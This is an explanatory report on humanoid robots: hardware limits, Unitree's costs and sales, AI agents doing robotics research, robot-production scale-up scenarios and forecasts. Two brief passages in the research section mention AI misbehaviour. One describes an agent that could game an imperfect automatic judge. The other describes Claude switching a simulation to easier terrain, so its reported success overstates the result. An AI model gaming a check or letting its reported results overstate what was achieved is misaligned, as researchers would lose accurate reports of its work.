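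Robots with cameras and simple grippers have since done more than this argument might suggest. Physical Intelligence's robots used a key, guided by cameras near their fingers rather than force sensors. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist showed two robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again. Roboticists were most impressed by how little preparation this took, according to Understanding AI. Generalist said it had prepared for only a handful of days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. In Xu and colleagues' simulated peg task, the robot needed a looser fit without its wrist camera, which also suggests that a camera can partly substitute for touch.

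However, none of these robots learned fine work just by watching people. Physical Intelligence used teleoperated examples, and Generalist used recordings from devices that people wore. Figure's Helix 2.5 challenges Brooks's argument more directly, because pretraining on videos of human behaviour greatly improved its results. But its chores, such as making beds, don't require delicate finger movements.

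Brooks's claim about video and human-level dexterity therefore still stands, though the grippers show that robots can do a lot of useful work without artificial skin. Touch probably matters most where a camera can't see, as when someone feels for a key in a pocket or pushes a plug into the back of a computer. It also matters when an object gives no visible warning before it slips or breaks. Jacobs, in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, describes touch feedback as an unsolved problem.

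### Fifteen minutes of work, ten minutes of rest

A motor that pushes twice as hard needs about twice the current and produces about four times as much heat, because the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Crouching is especially demanding because the knee motors have to push the whole time, even when the robot isn't moving.

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system that lets a person remotely control a humanoid robot's whole body. The robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous use. If the researchers ran it for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

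Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has the same problem, but it has improved. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis described the change on a podcast in July 2026. The last column below gives the calculated share of time the robot can spend working.

| | Work | Rest | Share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year or two earlier, carrying a box of a couple of kilograms | 5 minutes at most | 30 to 60 minutes | 8% to 14% |
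| July 2026 | 5 to 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% to 60% |

Working time has at least doubled, which is fast for hardware, but it is still far from a full shift. According to Understanding AI, it's unclear whether other makers' robots overheat as badly as Unitree's, because Unitree designs for a low price and researchers know its robots best.

Battery life also limits how long robots can work. Unitree (2026) says the G1 runs for about two hours on a charge. Rivière and Denain argued that robots can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day, but a G1 would need ten full charges to do that, even if it never overheated. With a larger battery, running time grows by less than battery capacity, because the robot uses more energy carrying the extra weight. A robot arm bolted to the floor can run on mains power, so it doesn't have this limit.

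When a legged robot's motors stop, it falls over. The energy of the fall is roughly the robot's mass times gravity times half its height. For Unitree's G1, which weighs 35 kg and stands 1.32 metres tall, this is like dropping a 23 kg weight from one metre. For Unitree's H1-2, which weighs 70 kg and is nearly 1.8 metres tall, it is like dropping 63 kg from the same height. The smaller robot is much safer to be near, but it has a shorter reach and less strength.

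Companies deal with this danger in different ways. Agility Robotics, whose Digit humanoids move goods in warehouses, keeps them in enclosures away from workers and plans to let them work outside the enclosures once they can slow down or stop when somebody comes close. 1X has made its home robot light and soft enough to reduce injuries, but the company won't accept families with young children in the trials it plans for late 2026. Unitree pads its robots and lets some parts slide on impact, which it claims cuts the peak force by 30% to 50%.

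Some faults appear only after months of use. A few of Agility's robots that had been working for a while began to lose the use of a leg whenever they crouched, then worked perfectly once upright. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with use. Eventually, crouching pulled one of its cables loose, and straightening the leg pushed the cable back in. The fault took thousands of steps to develop, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it.

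Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends once every two seconds for 20 hours a day takes about a year and a half to reach that number. Engineers can bend a wire faster on a test rig, but there they can test only for faults they have thought of. To find the others, they have to wait for robots to wear out at work, and more computing power does little to shorten that wait.

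### Why the average price fell by 72%

Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026), a report on Unitree's presentation to investors, gives the company's gross margins, the share of the price left after production costs. We can use these margins to estimate what each robot cost to make.

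| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Implied production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.67% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 69.26% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 63.18% | 61,000 |

Between 2023 and 2025, Unitree's price per robot fell by 427,000 yuan, but its production cost per robot fell by only about 12,000 yuan, or 16%. Almost all of the price drop came out of Unitree's gross profit on each robot. The 2023 figures are a poor starting point because they cover only five robots. But even between 2024 and 2025, lower production costs account for only about a fifth of the price drop.

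Unitree also shifted to smaller robots. In 2023 it sold the full-size H1. The G1, about half a metre shorter, went on sale in May 2024 and soon became its main seller. Unitree's prospectus lists this shift and price cuts in 2025 among the reasons for its lower margins. If Unitree made no important price cuts before 2025, the shift explains most of the 2024 fall in price, which was 78% of the total fall in yuan.

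The shift to smaller robots could have continued in 2025. Suppose Unitree's large robots still sold for 593,400 yuan in 2024 and its smaller ones already sold for 166,400. Large robots would then have made up 22% of that year's sales, and dropping them would have produced the whole 2025 fall without any price cuts. This is an extreme case, because Unitree did cut prices, but it makes three quarters a reasonable minimum for the share of the fall due to smaller models.

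Starting prices can mislead in the other direction. Zheng reports that the basic G1 starts at 85,000 yuan, about half of what the average customer paid for a humanoid in 2025. The G1 has between 23 and 43 joints, depending on the version, and a cheap one may lack the hands it needs to manipulate objects. The R1 Air, an even smaller humanoid, starts at 29,900 yuan. If it sells well, the average price will fall again, even if no existing model gets cheaper.

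Unitree's robot dogs are better evidence of progress in manufacturing, because the company has made far more of them. Their average price fell by only 21% between 2023 and 2025, from 38,300 to 30,300 yuan, but the implied production cost fell by 39%.

### What a learning curve predicts

For many products, the cost of making one falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Workers get quicker, engineers remove unnecessary parts, and suppliers give better prices on larger orders. If *r* is the share saved at each doubling, and a robot cost *C*₀ when the total was *N*₀, then the cost when the total reaches *N* is

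*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *r*)^*k*, with *k* = log₂(*N* / *N*₀).

Here *k* is the number of doublings. Unitree's robot dogs give a rough estimate of *r*. Counting from the start of 2023, Unitree had sold 3,121 by the end of that year and 33,294 by the end of 2025, which is 3.4 doublings. The cost fell by 39% over the same period, or about 14% per doubling. Unitree had also sold robot dogs before 2023, so the true number of doublings is smaller and the rate is higher. For humanoids between 2024 and 2025, the same calculation gives only 7%. Changes in the mix of models distort both rates.

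Unitree had sold 5,632 humanoids by the end of 2025, at an implied cost of about 61,000 yuan each in that year. Continuing from there at the two rates gives:

| Total humanoids sold | Cost at 7% per doubling (yuan) | Cost at 14% per doubling (yuan) | Year, if annual sales double | Year, if they grow 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 33,000 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1,000,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 | 2032 | 2037 |

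The 40% case is close to Unitree's forecast that its revenue in the first half of 2026 would be 36% to 45% higher than a year earlier. Unit sales may have grown faster, since prices were falling.

Even at the faster rate, the millionth robot would cost only 68% less to make than a robot did in 2025. Prices fell by more than that in the previous two years, but this cost reduction would take another seven to twelve. Total sales double quickly when a company has sold only a few robots. They doubled about ten times in two years, from five robots to 5,632. Reaching a million would take fewer than eight more doublings, but would require selling nearly a million more robots.

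Costs could fall faster than these rates because Unitree has hardly begun to automate. Its workers still assemble its robots mostly by hand, and its production machinery was worth only about 11 million yuan at the end of 2025. But metal parts get cheaper much more slowly than computer chips, and about half of what Unitree spends on materials goes on mechanical parts such as castings and fasteners, with only 22% going on electronics.

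Prices can also fall without any progress in manufacturing. Four of Unitree's rivals had an average gross margin of 44% in 2025. If competition pushed Unitree's humanoid margin down to that level, a robot that costs 61,000 yuan to make would sell for about 110,000, a third less than the 2025 average price. The prospectus warns that weaker demand for rented robots could set off a price war. A forecaster could easily mistake the resulting drop in prices for a technical advance.

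### Who is buying them

Unitree said in a public statement that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting two-armed robots on wheels. Its prospectus reports 5,511 shipped and 5,215 sold, because some customers had not yet accepted delivery. The production figures differ more, with over 6,500 robots in the statement and 5,716 in the prospectus, perhaps because they count different things. Among the competitors Unitree lists, UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and Leju sold 910 humanoids of all sizes from 2023 through 2025.

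Most of these robots don't do ordinary work. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 were for research, data collection or entertainment. Unitree's list of uses begins with research, software development, education and performances. The company acknowledges that most humanoids on the market are still in trials and none has reached large-scale commercial use in everyday settings. Agility, whose humanoids work in warehouses, had deployed hundreds of them by the time of Jacobs's article.

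These sales still help progress, because laboratories get robots to experiment on and large orders bring down the cost of parts. But they are weak evidence that robots can do enough useful work to justify their price. A university might accept a G1 that works for 15 minutes and then stops for ten, but a warehouse manager probably wouldn't. Demand from laboratories and stage shows is also limited, so another hundredfold increase in sales would need customers who want the robots for their labour.

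### The other 80 dollars

Those customers pay for more than the robot. Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, estimates that of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots, about $20 goes on the machine itself. Jacobs reports that the remaining $80 covers safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. Understanding AI makes a less extreme claim, that the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deployment.

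A 72% cut in the robot's price lowers a project's total cost by only about 14% if the robot accounts for a fifth of that cost, and by 36% if it accounts for half. The robot's price is therefore a poor guide to how fast businesses will adopt it, unless the other costs fall as well.

Humanoids might avoid some of the safety costs because they are light. Tesla's Optimus weighs 57 kg, while the heavy industrial arms that Kelkar's estimate is based on can do much more damage. But a light robot can fall over, which requires other precautions, and Agility's customers still have to pay for an enclosure as long as they keep Digit in one.

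Robots that generalise better should also be cheaper to install, since engineers would spend less time preparing each site and task. But they may cost more to maintain. When a conventional robot makes a mistake, an engineer can look for the faulty line in its program. A neural network has no such line, so it can be much harder to find out why the robot dropped a box and prevent a repeat.

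## Could AI research and robot-built robots speed up progress?

The trends in data, prices and hardware mostly reflect research and manufacturing done by people. Two feedback loops could change that. AI systems could do more of the research by writing robot software, designing experiments and building simulators. Later, robots could help make more robots, along with the factories, chips and mines they depend on. Researchers have begun to test the research loop on real machines, but the case for the production loop still rests almost entirely on estimates.

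### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a robot dog. Each team had to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of its own, and finally autonomously. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, while the other had only the internet.

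In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks with a robot dog, and the team without Claude completed six. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest connection method, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was quicker at some later tasks, including writing the program to steer the dog. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

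Two teams on a single day can't show how large the benefit usually is. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model did the programming tasks three times.

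| | Time for the four tasks both human teams finished | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes | 1,045 |

The model was almost 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but the team were beginners, and a roboticist who had used this kind of robot dog before wouldn't have needed three hours. The model also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it couldn't make the small, quick corrections needed to bring it all the way. A more experienced Anthropic researcher wrote a program that fetched the ball. None of the tasks required controlling the dog's individual joints, which is harder.

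Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, so these gains came from general progress in language models. If that continues, robot laboratories will keep getting better programming help without paying to develop it.

### Agents that run the experiments

A coding agent is a language model that can write a program, run it, read the results and try again. Robotics researchers have used such models to write rewards, the formulas that score a robot's attempts in reinforcement learning. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, credits a system called Eureka with the basic loop, in which a language model writes a reward, checks the training results and revises the reward. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by people on some walking and handling tasks.

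Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, let Claude run most of a project to teach a simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground. They chose the general direction, and Claude changed the rewards, started training runs, stopped the bad ones and planned the next batch, across more than 70 experiments. In the best run, the robot lasted to the end of 97% of its attempts and followed the commanded speed fairly closely.

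Claude's most useful discovery was probably that terrain with boxes and stairs was why the simulator kept freezing. Claude switched to smoother slopes and bumps, which let more experiments finish but also gave the robot easier ground to cross. The robot's success is therefore no evidence that it could climb stairs.

Agents can also write the program that controls the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPIRE, a system in which an agent looks at camera images from before and after each step of a failed attempt and repairs the program. On one set of handling tasks, these repairs and a library of earlier solutions raised the success rate from 14% to 62%.

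Experiments on real robots are harder to automate. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of experiments on two-armed robots. People first recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. The agents used these recordings to write a program that recognises success and, with human feedback, a routine that puts the objects back after each attempt. The agents then worked alone, choosing training methods, running trials and reading the logs.

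All three agents the researchers compared could solve a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. On the real robot, two of the three failed because friction and contact vary from one attempt to the next. With a wider choice of methods, agents reached 99% success on jobs such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. But the robot had several tries at each job, which makes 99% easier to reach than it would be on the first try. For example, a robot that succeeds on 44% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The researchers count retries on purpose because they want robots that recover from mistakes.

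### What still has to wait

An agent can read papers, write code, propose rewards and search logs much faster than a person. It can't make a glass fall faster or a wire wear out sooner. If software work takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI does that work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of programming and analysis and six weeks of trials on a robot. If AI makes the programming and analysis 20 times as fast, roughly the gain in Project Fetch, the whole project takes 6.2 weeks, making it 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming and analysis took no time, the project would still take six weeks because of the trials.

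One way to save time is to run the trials in parallel on more robots. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, the time for the block-pushing task fell from about five hours to two, and the time for inserting pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots gave a little over twice the speed. Each robot was idle more of the time because the agents had to read one another's work, and the cost of running the language models grew faster than the number of robots.

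Simulation can avoid some of the waiting, but testing an idea there still takes far more resources than coming up with it. Li and colleagues give the example of Eurekaverse, a system that invents training environments. One full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors, because the only way to find out whether an environment is useful is to train a robot in it.

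A person or an automatic judge also has to decide whether the robot succeeded. In one comparison of 13 automatic judges, the best scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An agent that tries thousands of programs against such a judge may end up with one that the judge wrongly counts as a success. Better judges would help a great deal, and building them is a software problem, so AI research could speed up this step too.

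Robots and their software have not yet completed a loop in which each improvement they make to themselves makes the next one easier. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey that found no independently verified case of this recursive self-improvement. The experiments do show AI doing some of the work that people did in robotics research, but data collection and endurance tests are harder to shorten.

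### From robot factories to more factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen once AI could do people's thinking cheaply and control machines as well as people control their bodies. They expect this to follow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, because thinking tasks have more data and fewer practical complications than physical ones. They divide the process into three stages.

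At first, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones on each worker let it give advice and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would double as individuals work better, triple as firms are better run, and double again as office workers move to manual jobs. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. This increase can happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

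Robots then take over the physical work, including making robots. Growth can compound at that point, because more robots can build more factories, which make more robots. Finally, tiny machines might build things at the scale of atoms. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to suggest that the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks. This last stage is by far the most speculative, since flies and rats can reproduce without industrial plants such as steelworks.

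The speed of the robot stage depends on how long the first doubling takes, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they had. If all of this output consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in roughly two years. Superhuman management might cut that to a year or less.

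The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot under expert AI control might be twice as productive and work three times as many hours, so it would earn

$40,000 × 2 × 3 = $240,000 a year.

If a robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to about a year, mainly because rapid growth would require building new factories quickly.

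The five-month estimate assumes that robots work around the clock with hardware no better than today's. But Unitree's G1 could work only 8 to 14 hours a day, with breaks for its motors to cool. That would stretch the five months to between 8 and 15, without accounting for factories.

Davidson and Hadshar settle on an initial doubling time of about a year, though their appendix also gives "a few years", a difference that becomes large over many doublings.

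### Ten doublings

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Going from 20,000 a year to 20 million is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). That would take 10 years if production doubled every year, or 30 years if it doubled every three years.

Growth might also speed up along the way. If robots get cheaper to make as factories make more of them, the same robot workforce can produce the next batch sooner. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. In a simple version, the doubling time halves after every one, three or five doublings:

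| Doubling time halves after | Years for ten doublings, starting at one year each | Starting at three years each |
|---|---|---|
| never | 10 | 30 |
| every five doublings | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| every three doublings | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| every doubling | 2 | 6 |

The pattern can't continue indefinitely. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, there would be infinitely many doublings within six years, so something else would have to limit growth before then.

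Unitree's costs suggest that the slower rows are more realistic. The cost of its robot dogs fell by an estimated 14% per doubling, which would halve the cost after 4.6 doublings, near the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range. The estimate for its humanoids is only 7%, so halving the cost would take almost ten doublings. At that rate, growth would hardly have sped up by the time production reached 20 million.

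Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how many robots existing industry could build if robots could truly replace human workers. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 135 billion kilograms in total. If they could switch half that capacity to 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Without the car factories, he calculates that it would take 17 years, starting from 10,000 robots a year and doubling production annually.

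The five-year version requires production to grow tenfold every year. Denain and Rivière report that when the US government redirected whole industries during the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold. But Todd guesses that advanced AI, by managing the work better, could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Todd's essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, expected production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about one year of superintelligent AI. Starting from 20,000 a year, production would have to double about every three weeks. Even a car factory built very quickly takes six months to build, so this forecast depends on a superintelligence finding manufacturing methods that no one has yet demonstrated.

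A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Going from 20,000 robots to 100 million takes about 12 doublings, so even this forecast implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months, which is fairly close to Davidson and Hadshar's initial rate. The sceptic differs from them mainly in doubting that such a prototype will exist soon and in not expecting growth to keep accelerating.

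### Gears, permits and people

Some parts are scarce. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a kind of precision gearbox, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers bought them all. Twenty million humanoids would need 120 million, or 40 times current annual output. Denain and Rivière argue that suppliers can expand, because making gearboxes doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand surges, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

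Minerals matter more as robot production grows. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. If each robot had a 2 kWh battery, which by Todd's figures would run Tesla's Optimus for less than seven hours, 20 million robots would use 2% of that output and a billion would use all of it.

Davidson and Hadshar answer that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. They also cite the human body as an example of what can be made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The historical argument is weaker for an economy that doubles every year, since miners and chemists would have far less time to adapt. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss natural resources as a limit on growth in a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

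**Permits and construction** can take longer than making the machines. The sceptic in Asterisk points to Waymo, which has working driverless taxis but will still need years to spread them widely. But Tesla's Shanghai factory went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Converting an old car plant in the United States can take as little as six months. So permits may affect where robot factories are built as much as how fast their number grows. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether this would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

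The work that still needs people could also limit growth. If robots do 90% of the work of making robots and people do the rest, the same number of people can make at most ten times as many robots. Making 1,000 times as many would require robots to do 99.9% of the work, including repairs, inspections and small tasks that were never automated. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of machine that stays expensive could similarly hold back all the others.

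The best reply is that companies can hire more people. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. That is a small workforce for such a large industry, though it excludes the workers who make the parts. In their scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year, and output of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Output would then double every 9 to 12 months with people still running the factories. Robot labour would therefore add little to growth at first, and would matter most once the industry grew so large that it began to run out of workers.

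### A robot that assembles its siblings

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots of its kind. He reasons that language models can already plan complex work, so once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, they will have the intelligence to combine them.

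Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. In early 2026, robots still couldn't wire up a PC or assemble furniture, even in a laboratory. A humanoid has dozens of joints, each with wiring, so even rare mistakes at each step would add up.

In a factory, engineers could make it much easier for one robot to assemble another by holding every part in a fixture, designing connectors that click into place, and sending a person to fix mistakes. If CATL's claims about its humanoids that plug in batteries are right, robots can already do some of this work. With such help, a robot might well assemble another by late 2028. Doing so unaided, day after day, would be a much greater achievement, and Gajewski doesn't specify which of the two he is predicting.

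Assembling a robot is a small part of making one. Researchers at Cornell University built a machine that copies itself from cubes with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube contains the machinery and the complete program for replication, according to The Engineer, so the machine only has to stack ready-made cubes. A humanoid that assembles other humanoids would likewise need finished motors, gearboxes, batteries and chips, and making those takes foundries, chemical plants, clean rooms and mines. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably won't ever replicate themselves, and expect a network of specialised factories to do it together.

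Assembly labour is also cheap compared with the rest of the robot. Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates imply that each worker in a mass-production factory would turn out 80 to 250 humanoids a year. At $40,000 a year per worker, that is $160 to $500 in wages per robot. Agility plans to have 500 staff at its own factory, with a target of 10,000 robots a year, or about $2,000 per robot at the same wage. Using robots to do the assembly for free would save the manufacturer that money, but production would still be limited by the supply of gearboxes.

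## What do current forecasts say, and how have earlier ones fared?

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, claimed that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability that year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In the same month Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated his prediction that the dexterity of robots in regular use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

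These two forecasts contradict each other. Many others only seem to, because one forecaster means a robot that people can buy and another means a robot that does the housework without help.

### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and has invested in the humanoid maker Figure, so it gains if people expect humanoids soon. Huang's claim has not held up well. In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said there was still no working humanoid that could simply take a person's place. But he has seen humanoids suddenly improve over the past couple of years at RoboCup, a robot football competition. They fall over less, and people no longer have to follow them around. The competition's trustees play against the robots every year, and he said this was getting less easy.

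Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has predicted that its Optimus robot could cost as little as $20,000 and go on sale to the public by the end of 2027. He thinks Optimus could become the biggest product ever made, though in January he said that only some of the robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Musk could meet his deadline with a robot that does very little housework by itself. 1X's Neo home robot, for example, is priced at $20,000 and still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

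Other company forecasts are about how many robots will be in use. Brooks mentions the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects its robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, nearly 900 times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Brooks writes that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 in 2025, according to figures from Unitree and the research firm Omdia. To reach a billion, shipments would have to grow by about 50% a year for 25 years, even if no robot ever wore out. Brooks calculates that total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. Morgan Stanley's forecast also assumes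 that the robots will be useful, so it isn't evidence that they will be.

Some people who sell robots are less optimistic. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics expects robots to take ten years to do useful work in homes. Agility's humanoids move bins in warehouses, so a long wait for home robots would do the company little harm.

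### Forecasts from people with less at stake

The website Metaculus combines dates and probabilities submitted by volunteers. Its question *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) is about a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy without help. In late 2025, its 18 forecasters expected one to be on sale in July 2041. On a related question, 53 forecasters expected a reliable and general household robot in August 2032. They gave it a 25% chance of arriving before late April 2029 and a 25% chance after June 2038.

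In December 2025, bettors on Manifold, a site that uses play money, put the chance of a reliable, general household robot before 2030 at 49%, according to Mantic's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. To qualify, the robot must get around homes with several floors, handle glassware safely and do at least five complete chores. Laundry, for example, includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting the clothes away.

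The Metaculus forecast implies a chance of only about 30% by the same deadline, assuming the probability rises evenly between its 25% and 50% dates. Two groups of amateurs, answering nearly the same question at about the same time, thus differed by almost 20 percentage points, so the precise dates on these sites don't deserve much trust.

Some estimates also change quickly. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. Its forecasters gave this a 45% chance in late 2025 and 74% by July 2026. They cited falling Chinese prices and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model among their reasons. The question's title specifies learning and price but not reliability, so a dependable household robot could still arrive much later.

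Forecasters on the site were more doubtful about Tesla. In October 2025, 161 of them expected Tesla's robots to become available to American consumers in May 2029, and they gave an 18% chance that Tesla would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 (Metaculus, 2024). By the same interpolation as before, their forecasts implied about a 30% chance that Tesla would meet Musk's deadline for public sales.

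Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had an estimate of 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031, based on forecasts from only 23 people. That is far fewer than one for every ten American households, but it is still extremely optimistic. The industry would have to sell about 2.7 times as many humanoids each year as the year before, and all of them would have to go to homes. Most now go to laboratories, data collection and entertainment.

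### The forecasts by target

The table groups these predictions by topic. The last two columns are mostly empty for Metaculus and Manifold because their combined estimates have no single argument behind them.

| Target | Prediction | Who and when | Date | Main reason given | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | humanoids match human-level ability | Huang, January 2026 | 2026 | AI behind chatbots will carry over to movement | Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and backs Figure |
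| Ability | robot matches a kindergartner at building with Lego | Metaculus, late 2025 | March 2027 | – | – |
| Ability | dexterity in use stays far below human hands | Brooks, 2025 | beyond 2036 | developers collect the wrong data and learn the wrong thing | his company sells wheeled robots |
| On sale | Optimus on sale to the public | Musk, by October 2026 | end of 2027 | same as Huang | runs Tesla |
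| On sale | Tesla robots available to US consumers | Metaculus, October 2025 | May 2029 | – | – |
| On sale | general-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% before 2030 | cheap hardware, better models | – |
| Dependable at home | reliable and general household robot | Manifold, December 2025 | 49% before 2030 | – | – |
| Dependable at home | reliable and general household robot | Metaculus, late 2025 | August 2032 | – | – |
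| Dependable at home | useful work in homes | Hurst, by October 2026 | about 2036 | more training data won't be enough | Agility sells warehouse humanoids |
| Dependable at home | robot on sale that can change a nappy | Metaculus, late 2025 | July 2041 | – | – |
| Numbers | 3.47 million humanoids sold for domestic tasks | Metaculus, October 2025 | before 2031 | – | – |
| Numbers | nearly 1 billion humanoids | Morgan Stanley, by October 2026 | 2050 | same as Huang | investment bank |

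Musk's and Hurst's forecasts could both be right, though they seem to be about nine years apart. Tesla could start selling Optimus in 2027, and customers could still wait until 2036 for a robot that does useful housework. Wording had an even larger effect in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where two similar-sounding questions produced dates 69 years apart.

The central forecasts for a dependable household robot range from about 2030 to 2036, excluding the nappy robot, which must meet a much higher safety standard. Holson's estimate of at least six years, made after Physical Intelligence completed his challenges, also falls in this period. The 25% and 75% dates in the Metaculus forecast alone are nine years apart, so the forecasters disagree with one another less than that group's own uncertainty would suggest.

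Something similar is true of AI forecasts in general. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from the experts' uncertainty about their own answers. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. When the institute surveyed the panel again in spring 2026, its members expected AI's overall impact to be larger than they had nine months earlier, which brought them closer to the companies' view on that question.

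After this sorting, forecasters still disagree about hands. Huang expected human-level ability in 2026, while Brooks doesn't expect human-level dexterity by 2036. Brooks, Hurst and LeCun doubt that the methods behind chatbots will be enough, even with much more robot data, but Huang and Musk assume they will be. Participants in Asterisk's debate also ask whether a good enough AI could do human work with today's robot bodies, or whether the robots' thumbs and sense of touch would still limit it.

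### What a model car can tell forecasters

Two of Metaculus's most popular questions are about artificial general intelligence, and only one includes a robot test. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, answer multiple-choice questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. In late July 2026, Metaculus's combined estimate was October 2032 for that question and August 2028 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires no robot.

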